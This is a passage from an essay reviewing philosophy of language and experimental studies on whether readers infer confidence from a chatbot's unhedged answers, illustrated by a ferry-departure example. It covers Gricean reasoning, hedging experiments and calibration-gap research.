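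She would have no reason to infer confidence, though, because the computer copies the platform number from a database and has no degree of certainty about it. A reliable link between words and facts is enough for her to believe the words, but to infer confidence she would need a link between the words and some state of the system that could properly be called confidence. Language models do have something like this, since researchers can measure model confidence. Whether the visitor can infer it from a model's wording depends on whether the wording varies with it.

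### Which routes survive?

The inference based on Grice's maxim of Quality assumes the most about the speaker: that she has evidence, can judge it and keeps quiet when it is too weak. If Almotahari is right that chatbots aren't cooperative, the derivation fails at its second step. Butlin and Viebahn's argument is a less direct objection, but it removes a reason for obeying the maxim, because a chatbot that guesses doesn't risk its reputation as a clerk would. Training could make up for this. The recalibrating thermometer has nothing to lose either, yet its readings improve after complaints. If developers trained a chatbot so that its unhedged answers were nearly always correct, the visitor could infer the ferry time directly from the wording. He would then be relying on the chatbot's record, as he does with a thermometer, rather than on Grice's maxim.

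As Grice understood it, the Quantity route also requires the speaker to have intentions. Bonard explains why with two stories adapted from Grice. In one, Ludo secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief near the scene of a murder, hoping that a detective will suspect her. In the other, the detective asks Ludo who did it, and Ludo looks him in the eye and throws the handkerchief down. Ludo communicates something only in the second story, because there he wants the detective to recognise what he is doing. By the same standard, leaving out "probably" carries an implicature only if the speaker meant the hearer to notice the omission and infer confidence from it.

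A reader can treat a missing hedge as evidence of reliability even if a chatbot cannot assert anything. The chatbot only has to hedge more often when its answers are less reliable. Suppose a thermometer works 90% of the time and, when broken, shows dashes instead of a number on nine readings out of ten. Out of 1,000 readings, 900 are numbers from a working thermometer and 10 are numbers from a broken one. Someone who sees a number can therefore be about 99% sure that the thermometer is working, although it has no intentions and has asserted nothing. If it never showed dashes, they could be only 90% sure, as they were before they looked.

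That arithmetic is the same under any theory of assertion. The problem with this approach is that real models hedge too rarely when they are wrong, as Sadi and colleagues found.

The default signal is the hardest to assess, because van Elswyk leaves open where it comes from. If it is a by-product of a norm of assertion, it disappears when nobody is asserting. If it comes from an unspoken "I know" in the grammar, somebody has to be the "I", and it isn't clear that a chatbot's sentence has one. If it is a convention among English speakers, the reader already knows it, and a chatbot's sentence can look like one that conveys knowledge even if the chatbot has no intentions. Even then, the words alone aren't enough. When Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from her worksheet, she doesn't signal that she knows it. The reader also has to take the sentence as an answer to his question, and chatbots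 present their output as answers.

However, a convention determines only what the sentence conveys, and the visitor still needs a reason to trust it. The clerk's honesty might be that reason, but with a chatbot the reason has to be that its wording matches its confidence.

The table compares the accounts on the two routes where they make a difference.

| Account | Who asserts the ferry time? | Quality | Default signal, if it comes from a norm |
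|---|---|---|---|
| Butlin and Viebahn | Nobody | Weakened: the chatbot has no reputation to protect | Absent |
| Williams and Bayne | The chatbot, in part | Holds as far as the chatbot has something like beliefs and evidence | Unclear: they give no norm for proto-assertion |
| Almotahari | Nobody | Fails: the chatbot isn't cooperative | Absent |
| Proxy accounts | The company | Concerns the company's evidence | The company signals that it knows |
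| Mallory | A character in a game | Holds only within the game | The character signals that it knows |
| Marsili | Depends on the conception of assertion | Depends on the conception | Depends on the conception |

### What readers may infer and what they will infer

Schlangen separates two effects that an assertion usually has together when people talk. It can change what the hearer believes and entitle him to that belief, because the speaker has committed herself and will face consequences if she had no good reason to say it. A machine's output can have the first effect without the second, and Schlangen worries that this leaves people "holding the buck when they don't expect it". If the visitor tells his friends to be at the quay by 21:30 and they miss the boat, he can't pass their complaints on to a chatbot as he could to the clerk.

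This kind of entitlement rests on a commitment, so whether the visitor has it depends on who, if anyone, is asserting. Evidence alone can also entitle him to a conclusion, as it does with the thermometer. Someone who has tested a chatbot and found that it nearly always hedges when its model confidence is low may infer confidence from an unhedged answer, even if he agrees with Almotahari that it asserts nothing. If he had no idea how often it hedges, he wouldn't be entitled to that inference, even if Williams and Bayne are right that it half asserts.

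Neither kind of entitlement determines what readers do. A cautious reader may ignore the wording of a chatbot whose hedges are reliable, and a trusting one may read confidence into a system that hardly ever hedges, even while knowing that nobody is speaking. Some people told Almotahari that they feel pressure to be polite to chatbots, which Almotahari compares to the discomfort some players feel when a video game rewards them for hurting a virtual dog. The players don't believe the dog is real, but the pretence affects how they feel. Likewise, a visitor could be certain that no clerk supplied "21:40" and still get the impression that somebody had checked.

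## Do people read a chatbot's words as they read a person's?

A visitor who reads "The last ferry leaves at 21:40" on a screen may or may not treat it as he would the same sentence from a clerk. Researchers can test this by showing everyone the same words and telling some people that a person produced them and others that a machine did. If the two groups interpret the words differently, the supposed speaker is the likely reason. Researchers have run such tests with ambiguous messages and ironic remarks, but none of the tests measured how confident readers think a speaker is when the speaker doesn't hedge, so they provide only indirect evidence about that inference.

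### Politeness to computers

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues proposed that people apply the social rules they follow with each other to computers too, an idea they called "Computers Are Social Actors". In their best-known experiment, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave higher ratings when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a different one or on paper, much as people soften criticism of someone in the room.

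That result may no longer hold. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023) reports a direct replication of the experiment in which participants showed no such politeness. It suggests that people treat a technology socially while it is still new. If so, people may treat chatbots socially now, as they once did desktop computers, but could stop within a generation.

Interpreting a chatbot requires more than being polite to it. Someone can thank a chatbot out of habit without any idea why it used the words it did, but to infer confidence from a missing "probably", they need some expectation about when the chatbot would have said it. In the talk *Human Agency & Theories of Machine*, the linguist Rick Nouwen asks whether people extend this kind of reasoning to machines, as they do politeness.

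### The word the speaker didn't use

Nouwen tested this in pilot studies, for which the talk gives no sample sizes. One used a game with three pictures, in which the speaker can say only "strawberry", "banana" or "apple". "Banana" fits two of the pictures, while "apple" fits only one of those two. A listener who hears "banana" can reason that the speaker would have said "apple" if she had meant the picture that "apple" fits, so she must mean the other one. When people believe a person chose the word, 94% of responses follow this reasoning. In the pilot, the words came from a bot and participants could also answer that the bot had made an error, yet 96% of responses followed the same reasoning. In another version of the game, 64% did, and Nouwen classes a further 29% as "confused".

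Nouwen doesn't think that this requires people to credit the bot with a mind. They may be reasoning about an idealised speaker who always picks the most informative word. Nouwen scores a word $u$ for a picture $s$ like this:

$$U(u,s) = \frac{1(u,s)}{\sum_{s'} 1(u,s')}$$

Here $1(u,s)$ is 1 if the word fits the picture and 0 if it doesn't, and the denominator counts the pictures the word fits. For the picture that both words fit, "apple" scores 1 and "banana" scores ½, so the ideal speaker says "apple" and uses "banana" only for the other picture. A listener can work this out without believing that the bot wants anything.

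Mayn, Loy and Demberg (2024), in *Capable but not cooperative?*, used a harder game and got a different result. They told 40 English speakers that ChatGPT had written a series of one-word messages, each meant to pick out one of three coloured shapes. ChatGPT could send only "red", "green", "circle" or "triangle". Participants first played the sender's role three times, so they knew that ChatGPT could not send "square" or "blue". For each of 24 messages, they then divided 100 points among the three shapes according to how likely they thought ChatGPT was to have meant each one.

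Eight of the 24 rounds tested the inference. In one, the message was "red", and the screen showed a red square, a red circle and a third shape that wasn't red. A participant could reason as follows:

1. "Red" fits both the square and the circle.
2. "Circle" would have fitted only the circle.
3. A helpful speaker who meant the circle would have sent "circle".
4. So ChatGPT meant the square.

The Quantity route to confidence has the same form, with "probably" in place of "circle".

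The other 16 rounds were controls. In four of them, for example, two of the shapes were identical, so nobody could tell which one ChatGPT's message referred to. In another four, the message fitted only one shape, and participants nearly always gave that shape the points, which shows that they understood the game.

Mayn and her co-authors compared the results with those of two earlier experiments that used the same game, described in *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (Mayn, Loy and Demberg, 2025). Participants in those experiments believed that the messages came from another adult or from a four-year-old child. After the game, participants in all the experiments explained why they had divided the points as they did in one of the test rounds.

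| Supposed speaker | Average points for the implied shape | Explained the inference | Said they had guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 70.8 | 17 of 40 | 16 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 60.4 | 11 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Four-year-old | 56.8 | 6 of 40 | 23 of 40 |

Someone who took "red" literally would give the square and the circle 50 points each. Participants gave the implied shape about 21 points more than that when the speaker was an adult, but only about 10 more when it was ChatGPT. The gap between ChatGPT and the child was small, though statistically significant in the test rounds. The researchers ran the experiments separately and didn't randomly assign participants to the three speakers, so differences between the groups may account for some of these gaps.

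The two games also differ in ways that make their results hard to compare. Nouwen's participants had to choose a picture or call the message an error, so a slight preference for the implied picture counted as a fully pragmatic answer. In the game with shapes, the same slight preference might earn 55 points. Many people also found the shapes difficult whoever was speaking, and fewer than half could explain the inference even when the speaker was an adult. People may draw an easy inference without considering who is speaking.

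### Knowing and meaning it

Another of Nouwen's pilots tested whether people consider what a bot knows. If a colleague says, "I looked at all the files. Some of our suspects have a criminal record," the listener will infer that some of them don't. If she says she only skimmed the report, the listener shouldn't infer this, because she may not know about the other suspects. Nouwen varied how much knowledge a bot claimed to have. All the responses reflected the "not all" inference when the bot claimed more knowledge, compared with 73% when it claimed less.

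This suggests that people check something like the competence assumption even when the speaker is a machine, though most still drew the inference from the bot that claimed to know less. A pilot can't show whether they would have been stricter with a person. Participants could judge the bot's knowledge only from what it said about itself, and the ferry visitor usually has no such statement.

Researchers can use irony to test whether people think a machine meant what it conveyed. Rao, Wu and Cai (2025), in *Neural Dynamics of AI-attributed Irony Reveal a Partial Intentional Stance*, showed Mandarin speakers short written dialogues. In one, someone says, "I ate fried chicken all day today," and the reply is "You ate so healthily!" The researchers told 30 participants that another person had written the replies and told 29 that an AI companion had. Each participant saw 40 replies that clashed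 with what came before, 40 that fitted and 80 neutral exchanges. Participants later said whether each clashing reply was ironic, polite, a misunderstanding or something else.

Participants called about 70% of the person's clashing replies ironic (842) and about 15% misunderstandings (177). For the AI's clashing replies, the figures were about 55% (634) and 39% (455). When participants called a reply ironic, they were about as likely to find it sarcastic rather than humorous whether it was attributed to the person or the AI. People therefore recognised irony from an AI, but they more readily assumed that an AI had got something wrong than that a person had.

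Rao and colleagues also recorded electrical activity in participants' brains. Voltage often rises about half a second after an unexpected word, a response called the P600, which researchers associate with the effort of reinterpreting a sentence. Irony raised the P600 by 0.62 microvolts when the reply came from a person and by 0.35 when it came from an AI. Rao and colleagues suggest that people try less hard to find an intention behind the AI's words. However, the increase was also smaller among participants who considered AI more trustworthy, and the researchers interpret that as a sign that these participants understood more easily. Because a smaller increase could mean either, the participants' own classifications are better evidence.

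Those classifications have a weakness too, because the researchers wrote the dialogues themselves and acknowledge that some may have sounded unnatural. Participants may have been more willing to blame an AI for an odd reply than to say that a person had misunderstood. They were also reading someone else's conversation, whereas the ferry visitor asked the question himself.

People make similar adjustments for human speakers. In some experiments that Wu and Cai describe, sentences that said too little made more sense to listeners who believed the speaker wasn't a native speaker. In another, listeners who heard a native speaker say "uh" looked at the object whose name was harder to find, such as a sewing machine, before the speaker named it. They relied less on a non-native speaker's "uh", apparently because someone speaking a foreign language may hesitate over any word. *Speaker effects in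 language comprehension* proposes that researchers treat artificial agents as a new group of speakers, as they already treat speakers of different ages or from different regions.

To treat chatbots in this way, readers need some idea of what chatbots are good and bad at. In an earlier study that Rao and colleagues cite, when readers believed a language model had written a text, their brains responded less to nonsensical content and more to grammatical mistakes. They seem to have expected correct grammar and unreliable facts. A reader with these expectations has reason to doubt a chatbot that says "The last ferry leaves at 21:40", even though nothing in the sentence itself gives a reason for doubt.

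### Capable, but not cooperative

After the game with the shapes, Mayn and colleagues explained the reasoning to participants and asked how likely ChatGPT was to be capable of it. The average answer was 4.05 out of 5. Even before the explanation, 25 of the 40 participants had described ChatGPT as choosing its message by ruling out the ambiguous one. Yet most of those who rated ChatGPT 5 out of 5 had given the implied shape few points during the game.

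Some participants probably hadn't seen the inference until the researchers explained it. Mayn and her co-authors also suggest that people may think ChatGPT can choose the most helpful message but not expect it to. Working out the sender's intention takes effort, and people may be less willing to make that effort for a machine. The participants knew only that ChatGPT had produced the messages at some point, and the messages never seemed to be addressed to them.

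Das, Demberg and Feit (2026), in *Must AI Spell It Out?*, found that people will also infer what a machine leaves unsaid when it gives spoken alerts. Their 114 participants each watched a grid of 24 changing numbers, six for each of four delivery drones, and clicked on any that became critical. Before each scene, they received a briefing on some of the problems to come, and during the scene a voice assistant gave alerts. For 56 participants, the assistant always named the drone and the problem, as in "drone 3, battery low". For the other 58, it left out whatever they could probably supply from the briefing, and might say only "battery low".

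After one of these shortened alerts, the participant's first click was correct 92.7% of the time. Someone relying only on the literal words would have been right 29% of the time. By the end of the scene, participants had found the right number after 95.3% of shortened alerts and 97.9% of full ones. They found it about half a second sooner with shortened alerts, counting from when the assistant began to speak. They needed more time to think after a shortened alert ended, but less than the shorter alert had saved them.

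The 29% figure makes the inference look more impressive than it was, because "Battery low" tells a participant which four numbers to look at, and he can then read them. But Das and colleagues found that participants had 58% higher odds of clicking on a number first if they had expected it to become critical, even after allowing for the value on the screen. So they did use the briefing, though it doesn't explain all the correct clicks.

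The experiment shows that people will fill in what a machine leaves out when they have enough information and a reason to. It had no human speaker, so it can't show whether they would have done this more often with a person's alerts.

### Why the results differ

The drone assistant was more obviously a partner than ChatGPT was. A fictional Mission Control gave it and the participant the same briefing, and participants heard that it was there to help them. They didn't consider the assistant that shortened its alerts any more competent or trustworthy than the one that didn't, so its success doesn't seem to have depended on participants thinking unusually highly of it. Mayn and colleagues cite a similar result by Peña and others, who found that people at first considered a computer partner's point of view less than a human's. The difference disappeared when the researchers stressed that the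 computer and the person were working towards a shared goal.

The drone game also gave people more practice and a stronger incentive to work out what an alert meant. They played 20 scenes, and a shortened alert was little use unless they understood it before the problem passed. They never saw a score, but the numbers on the screen could help them confirm a guess. In the shapes game, a participant who couldn't decide could give each candidate 50 points and move on.

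The two tasks also required different kinds of inference. To complete "battery low", the participant only had to remember that drone 3's battery was due to fail, without considering what else the assistant might have said. To choose the red square, he had to notice that ChatGPT could have sent "circle" and assume it would have if it had meant the circle. People may be good at filling gaps from what they already know but poor at reasoning about what a machine could have said instead.

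People's ideas about machines have changed too, which makes it risky to compare studies from different years. In older experiments that Mayn and colleagues review, people often made allowances for a computer, for instance by interpreting "on the right" from its point of view. But Loy and Demberg found in 2023 that people left more of the perspective-taking to a computer than to a human partner, and more to a modern computer than to an old one. Rao and colleagues cite an early study in which people found a computer's irony about as deliberate as a person's, the opposite of their own result.

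Participants in the shapes game rated their experience with ChatGPT at only 2.08 out of 5. More experienced users may expect more cooperation from a chatbot, or they may have learned how often it gets things wrong. Neither that study nor the one on irony can show which, and Rao and colleagues didn't measure how familiar their participants were with AI.

### From these inferences to a missing hedge

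The shapes game is most relevant to the Quantity route, because both depend on what a speaker would otherwise have said. If people reason less about the words ChatGPT didn't use than about the words an adult didn't use, they may also infer less confidence when ChatGPT leaves out "probably".

However, they won't necessarily be more cautious. A participant who doesn't consider that the speaker could have said "circle" still knows he is guessing, because he has two red shapes to choose from, whereas a visitor who has been given a single departure time may see no reason to hesitate if it doesn't occur to him that the chatbot could have said "probably". Less pragmatic reasoning could therefore leave him just as willing to go to the quay at 21:30, even though he has no view of how confident the chatbot was.

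The default signal should work differently, because it doesn't depend on what the speaker might have said instead. The visitor would automatically hear confidence in a chatbot's sentence and would need effort to disregard it. The lower scores for ChatGPT's messages don't count against this, because that game tested reasoning about alternatives.

The irony study shows that people can stop treating a machine's words as deliberate, but something usually has to prompt them. Praising someone's healthy diet after a day of fried chicken is odd enough that the reader has to decide whether it was a joke or a mistake. An ordinary answer like "The last ferry leaves at 21:40" gives the reader no reason to wonder. Nouwen's pilot on knowledge is more relevant here because it suggests that readers can take account of how much a machine knows if they are given some indication of it. The drone study is the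 least relevant because its participants were working out which drone the assistant meant, not how sure it was.

A direct test would need four groups of readers. Two would read the unhedged ferry time, one believing it came from a clerk and the other believing it came from a chatbot. The other two would read the same answer with "probably", again from either a clerk or a chatbot. Each reader would rate how sure they thought the speaker was. Suppose the clerk's average rating was 90% without the hedge and 60% with it, while the chatbot's was 85% without it and 75% with it. Both unhedged answers would sound confident, but leaving out "probably" would add 30 points for the clerk and only 10 for the chatbot. The rest of the chatbot's 85% would have to come from something else, such as a general belief that computers are good with timetables. Ratings of the unhedged answers alone couldn't separate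 the effect of such a belief from the effect of leaving out "probably".

### Do people hold chatbots to the same norms?

Even if readers don't reason about the hedge, they may expect a chatbot to follow the same rules as a person who states something. Markus Kneer, who ran many of the experiments on when people may state something, leads a project on this called NIHAI. According to the University of Graz's *Norms of Assertion in linguistic Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI)*, the project will examine what people in several languages and cultures expect of an AI in conversation and how they react when it breaks a rule. The researchers also want to know whether these expectations and reactions depend on the stakes, the system's role and how much of a mind people think it has.

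The project has not yet published results on assertion. HERA's *NIHAI*, a summary from the European programme that helps to fund the project, lists several experiments in progress that compare the norms for chatbots with those for people. Another study in progress examines how training on human feedback relates to norms of assertion. The four papers released so far are about moral judgement, trust and responsibility, harm to chatbot users, and fake news. In one, Kneer and Viehoff found that people hold AI and humans to different moral standards. Participants were more likely to say that an AI should choose the fair option, even when another would do more good overall, than to say the same of a human. That result is about decisions, and people might still judge a chatbot's statements by the same standard as a person's.

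A study could test this by putting a chatbot in the place of Carlos, who told a traveller her gate number on a hunch. If people objected just as strongly when the chatbot had no good evidence, they would be holding it to much the same standard. But they might not expect it to meet that standard. A visitor can believe that a chatbot should state a ferry time only if it knows it, and also that chatbots break this rule very often. He would then have grounds to complain about a wrong answer, but no reason to infer from an unhedged answer that the chatbot was confident.

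## How confident do readers take an unhedged chatbot answer to be?

Suppose the visitor has just read "The last ferry leaves at 21:40" on his phone. A researcher could ask him how sure the chatbot seemed, ask him how likely the ferry is to leave at 21:40, or watch whether he looks up the time. These measures can give different results. He may think the chatbot sounded certain and still check the time, because he has heard that chatbots make things up. Researchers have mostly measured whether people believe an answer or act on it, and less often asked how sure the speaker seemed.

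### Rely on the answer or look it up

Zhou and colleagues measured reliance with a trivia game in late 2023. They asked 25 people in the United States about obscure capital cities, such as Palau's. For each question, players saw only the opening words of a reply from an AI agent named Marvin, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", so they had little besides the wording to go on. They then chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later.

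Players relied on Marvin 86.3% of the time when the opening gave no sign of confidence or doubt, 89.4% when it expressed certainty and 9.5% when it expressed uncertainty. They therefore relied on unhedged answers almost as often as on answers that claimed certainty. With milder phrases, 44% of players relied on answers that began "I think it's" and 16% on those that began "Maybe it's".

All 25 players relied on Marvin's statement when it began "I know it's", compared with 86% when it was unhedged, a difference of three or four players. This fits van Elswyk's theory that an unhedged statement already signals knowledge, so adding "I know" shouldn't change much. But the players' choices would look the same if they had reasoned that Marvin would have said "maybe" when unsure, or if they trusted Marvin unless they had a reason not to.

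The game may also have exaggerated the effect of wording. Each player saw 106 openings, nearly all with some remark about confidence, and could easily have concluded that the task was to react to those remarks. The ferry visitor sees only a departure time and has no such series to compare it with.

Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) later ran a similar game in five languages, described in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*. They gave bilingual speakers 30 geography questions each, along with the start of an AI agent's reply to each question. They report that people tend to rely on unhedged answers even more than on answers that express certainty. The earlier game found the opposite order for these two kinds of answer, but in both games people relied on unhedged answers far more than on hedged ones.

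The bilingual speakers were more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation. Rathi and colleagues had thought this might happen because Japanese speakers use expressions like "I think" and "maybe" more routinely, so each one is weaker evidence of doubt. If that is the reason, an unhedged answer should be stronger evidence of confidence in Japanese. For example, a speaker might be sure of 70% of her answers, and hedge 95% of the answers she is unsure of and 50% of the rest. When she hedges, there is a 55% chance that she is sure, compared with 23% for the harbour clerk. When she doesn't hedge, the chance is 96%, compared with the clerk's 91%. Readers who adjust for a language's habits should therefore find an unhedged answer slightly more convincing in Japanese than in English.

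### Hedged and unhedged medical answers

A larger experiment used complete answers and let people check them. Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw a fictional search engine's answers, adapted from real replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Four of the eight answers were wrong.

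One group saw only unhedged answers, which began with "Yes" or "No". For two other groups, a hedge replaced that opening in a random half of the answers. The hedges were either first-person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", or impersonal, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like". A fourth group saw no AI answers. Everyone could search the internet.

| Answers from the AI | Final answer matched the AI's | Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | Final answer correct |
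|---|---|---|---|
| Never hedged | 80.9% | 3.95 | 63.9% |
| First-person hedge in half | 74.8% | 3.66 | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedge in half | 77.6% | 3.80 | 67.9% |
| None | 58.4% | not asked | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people less confident in the AI's answers, less likely to agree with them, and more likely to be right themselves. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same direction, which could have been due to chance. But Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the unhedged answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, so these hedges evidently reduce agreement too.

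The group without AI answers did best, because the AI was wrong half the time and people often followed it. When an answer was wrong and the AI never hedged, 33% of participants' final answers were right, compared with 65% for people who had no AI. People who saw unhedged answers also checked less. They reported basing their answer on their own internet search for 19% of questions, compared with 93% for people without the AI. A visitor who reads 21:40 on his phone may likewise not check the harbour's website.

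Adding a hedge doesn't always have this effect, and some ways of showing uncertainty backfire. *U-Lens* lists studies in which expressions of uncertainty changed people's trust, confidence, reliance or decisions. But *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports that people agreed with an AI more when it marked single words or word fragments as uncertain, and became no better at spotting its errors. Uncertainty shown for the whole answer made people less confident in their own final answers. Perhaps marking a few words as doubtful made the unmarked ones look more certain, which would be a missing-hedge effect within a single answer. Or the display may simply have made the system look more sophisticated.

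### The calibration gap

Unlike those two experiments, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared people's confidence with the model's own and called the difference the calibration gap. In their illustration, a model assigns its chosen answer a probability of 46%, while a person who reads its explanation thinks the answer is 95% likely to be right.

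The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o on trivia questions with short answers. For each question, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned, then had it explain its answer. Participants read the explanation and estimated how likely the answer was to be right, without seeing the model's confidence. In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations, such as one that began "The answer is [A] Velocity".

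To measure how far confidence was from accuracy, the researchers sorted answers into groups by how much confidence people had in them. If people gave a group of answers 90% on average and 60% of them were right, the error for that group was 0.30. The overall score, called expected calibration error, averages these errors and gives larger groups more weight:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

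Here $B_m$ is a group of answers, $N$ is the total number of answers, and "conf" and "acc" are the group's average confidence and accuracy. The researchers calculated the same score from model confidence.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the models had been told to make sound unsure ("I am not sure"), fairly sure ("I am somewhat sure") or sure ("I am sure"). Readers' confidence rose at each step, for all three models. The researchers then worked out how well readers would have done if the wording had always matched the model's confidence. In the table, the gap is the readers' error minus the model's own.

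| Model | Model's own error | Readers' error, default wording | Readers' error, matched wording | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.160 | 0.046 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.137 | 0.071 |
| GPT-4o (small) | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.024 | −0.030 |

With the default wording, readers were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, readers rated the right one higher about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer about 75% of the time or more, so it contained useful information that was mostly missing from their explanations. When the wording matched the model's confidence, the readers' figure rose to between 65% and 69%.

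The improvement is probably smaller than the table suggests. No participant used a system whose wording followed its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed people all three kinds of wording regardless of model confidence, then kept only the ratings where the two happened to match. They also chose the cut-off points between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, those cut-offs reduced readers' error from 0.264 to 0.150. The average error over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.203, a little over half of that improvement. The explanations also differed in length, and longer ones made people more confident, so wording may not account for the whole change.

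Part of the starting error may come from the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The small GPT-4o was right on 85% of a broad sample of trivia questions but on only 63% of those in the experiment, so a reader who correctly judged it to be good at trivia would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose readers had the largest error, because it was right about half the time on both the full test and the selected questions.

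These are old models. GPT-3.5 got 63% of the full multiple-choice test right. In the study by Rathi and colleagues, GPT-4o got 81% of a large part of the same test right, though with different prompts. As models improve, a reader who assumes that every answer is probably right will become better calibrated without learning anything from the wording, but still won't be able to tell which answers are wrong.

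### Confidence without any words

People may expect a machine to be sure of its answers before they have read any, so the missing hedges may not fully explain the high ratings. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments that tested this, with 52 to 113 participants each. In most of them, participants watched somebody else choose which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern, then rated how confident the chooser seemed from 0 to 100. The chooser was supposedly either another participant or a machine, but the researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, with the same accuracy and speed.

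| Task | Machine described as | Confidence rating, machine | Confidence rating, person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the pattern, at human speed | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
| Find the pattern, faster and more regular | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Find the pattern, faster and more regular | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Say which country has more (or fewer) people | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Name the emotion on a face | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

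The machine seemed more confident in every task with a factual answer, but not when the task was to read emotions. In another experiment, participants made their own choice first and could change it after hearing advice. They changed it to match the advice more often when the advice came from an algorithm.

Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people credited the machine with confidence because they thought it was good at the task. To test this, they showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%, and then had both perform equally well. Participants still rated the first algorithm as more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1, so believing that an algorithm has been accurate can raise the confidence people see in identical choices.

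Beliefs about ability may not be the only cause. That difference of nearly four points came from a 25-point difference in accuracy, whereas calling the chooser a machine added between four and twelve points. And if only beliefs about ability mattered, people should have seemed more confident than machines at reading emotions, but they did not. Colombatto and Fleming suggest that a general tendency to see machines as confident may have offset people's expected advantage, or that participants paid more attention in that task to the chooser's speed, which was the same for people and machines.

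This competes with the missing-hedge explanation because the choosers could only pick an option, such as the left-hand image, and couldn't add "probably". Participants therefore couldn't have inferred confidence from a missing hedge, yet they saw more confidence in the machine. The visitor may be doing the same with his ferry time. If he thinks computers are good with timetables, he could take the chatbot to be sure of 21:40 without noticing how it phrased the answer.

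The rival explanation also has gaps. It accounts for the difference between a machine and a person, but not for why an unhedged answer from the harbour clerk sounds confident too. By itself, it can't explain why reliance on Marvin fell from 86% to 9.5% when the opening words expressed doubt. The gap between the choosers' much lower ratings of 54 to 64 and that 86% doesn't show that the wording made the difference, because the pattern was hard to see and the participants were answering a different question.

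### Two readers who give the same rating

It may seem that if adding a hedge lowers a reader's confidence, leaving it out must have raised it. It does have to raise it a little, if the reader is consistent. His confidence before he reads the answer should equal the average of what it would be with and without a hedge, weighted by how often he expects each:

$$P(\text{sure}) = P(\text{hedge})\,P(\text{sure} \mid \text{hedge}) + P(\text{no hedge})\,P(\text{sure} \mid \text{no hedge})$$

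But if a reader expects the chatbot to hedge very rarely, the lack of a hedge barely changes how confident he takes it to be. One reader might think the chatbot is sure of 90% of its answers about ferries, and expect it to hedge only 15% of the answers it is unsure of and 1% of the rest. A second reader, who has no special faith in computers, might expect the same of the chatbot as of the clerk, that it is sure of 70% of its answers and hedges 80% of those it is unsure of and 10% of the rest.

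| Reader | Thinks the chatbot is sure, before reading | After an unhedged answer | After a hedged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts computers, expects few hedges | 90% | 91% | 38% |
| Treats the chatbot like the clerk | 70% | 91% | 23% |

Both readers are 91% confident in an unhedged answer, and both lose most of that confidence when they see "probably". An experiment comparing hedged with unhedged answers would find a large effect for both. Yet the missing hedge added only one percentage point to the confidence of the first reader, who relied almost entirely on his faith in computers, and 21 points to that of the second.

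The experiments with words compared the last two columns, and Colombatto and Fleming's results bear on the first.

| Source | What the researchers varied | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Doubt, certainty or neither in the opening words | People rely on an unhedged answer about as much as on one that claims certainty |
| Kim and colleagues | No hedges, or hedges in half of the answers | First-person hedges lower confidence and agreement |
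| Steyvers and colleagues | Default wording, or three stated levels of confidence | Readers follow stated confidence, and default wording leaves them poorly calibrated |
| Colombatto and Fleming | Whether a machine or a person made a wordless choice | Machines seem more confident even when nobody could have hedged |

Kim and colleagues come closest to testing how a missing hedge affects readers, because their participants saw systems with different hedging rates. On average, participants rated unhedged answers no higher when the system hedged elsewhere (3.88 with first-person hedges, 3.95 with impersonal ones) than when it never hedged (3.95), though the researchers didn't test these differences for significance. If people inferred confidence from a missing hedge, they should have rated unhedged answers higher when the system often hedged.

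The researchers had placed the hedges at random, so the absence of a hedge was uninformative, but the participants don't seem to have realised this. Of the 186 who saw hedges, 102 said the system hedged because it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting information. One participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, it was probably right. The system had never claimed to be confident, so this person must have been reacting to answers without a hedge.

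Two explanations could reconcile such remarks with the flat ratings. Frequent hedging may have made people doubt the whole system, hiding any boost to its unhedged answers. Or people who saw no hedges may have assumed that the system would hedge if it were unsure, and eight answers gave them little reason to think otherwise. They would then have found its unhedged answers just as convincing as people who did see hedges. The second explanation is more worrying for the visitor, because it means that a chatbot that never hedges can be as convincing as one that hedges when it is unsure.

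### A test that would separate the explanations

To find out how the missing hedge affects readers' confidence, researchers would have to keep the answer the same and change what readers believe about the speaker. Everyone would read "The last ferry leaves at 21:40." Half would believe that it came from the clerk and half from a chatbot. Within each half, one group would know nothing about how often the speaker hedges, a second that the speaker hedges whenever unsure, and a third that the speaker never hedges.

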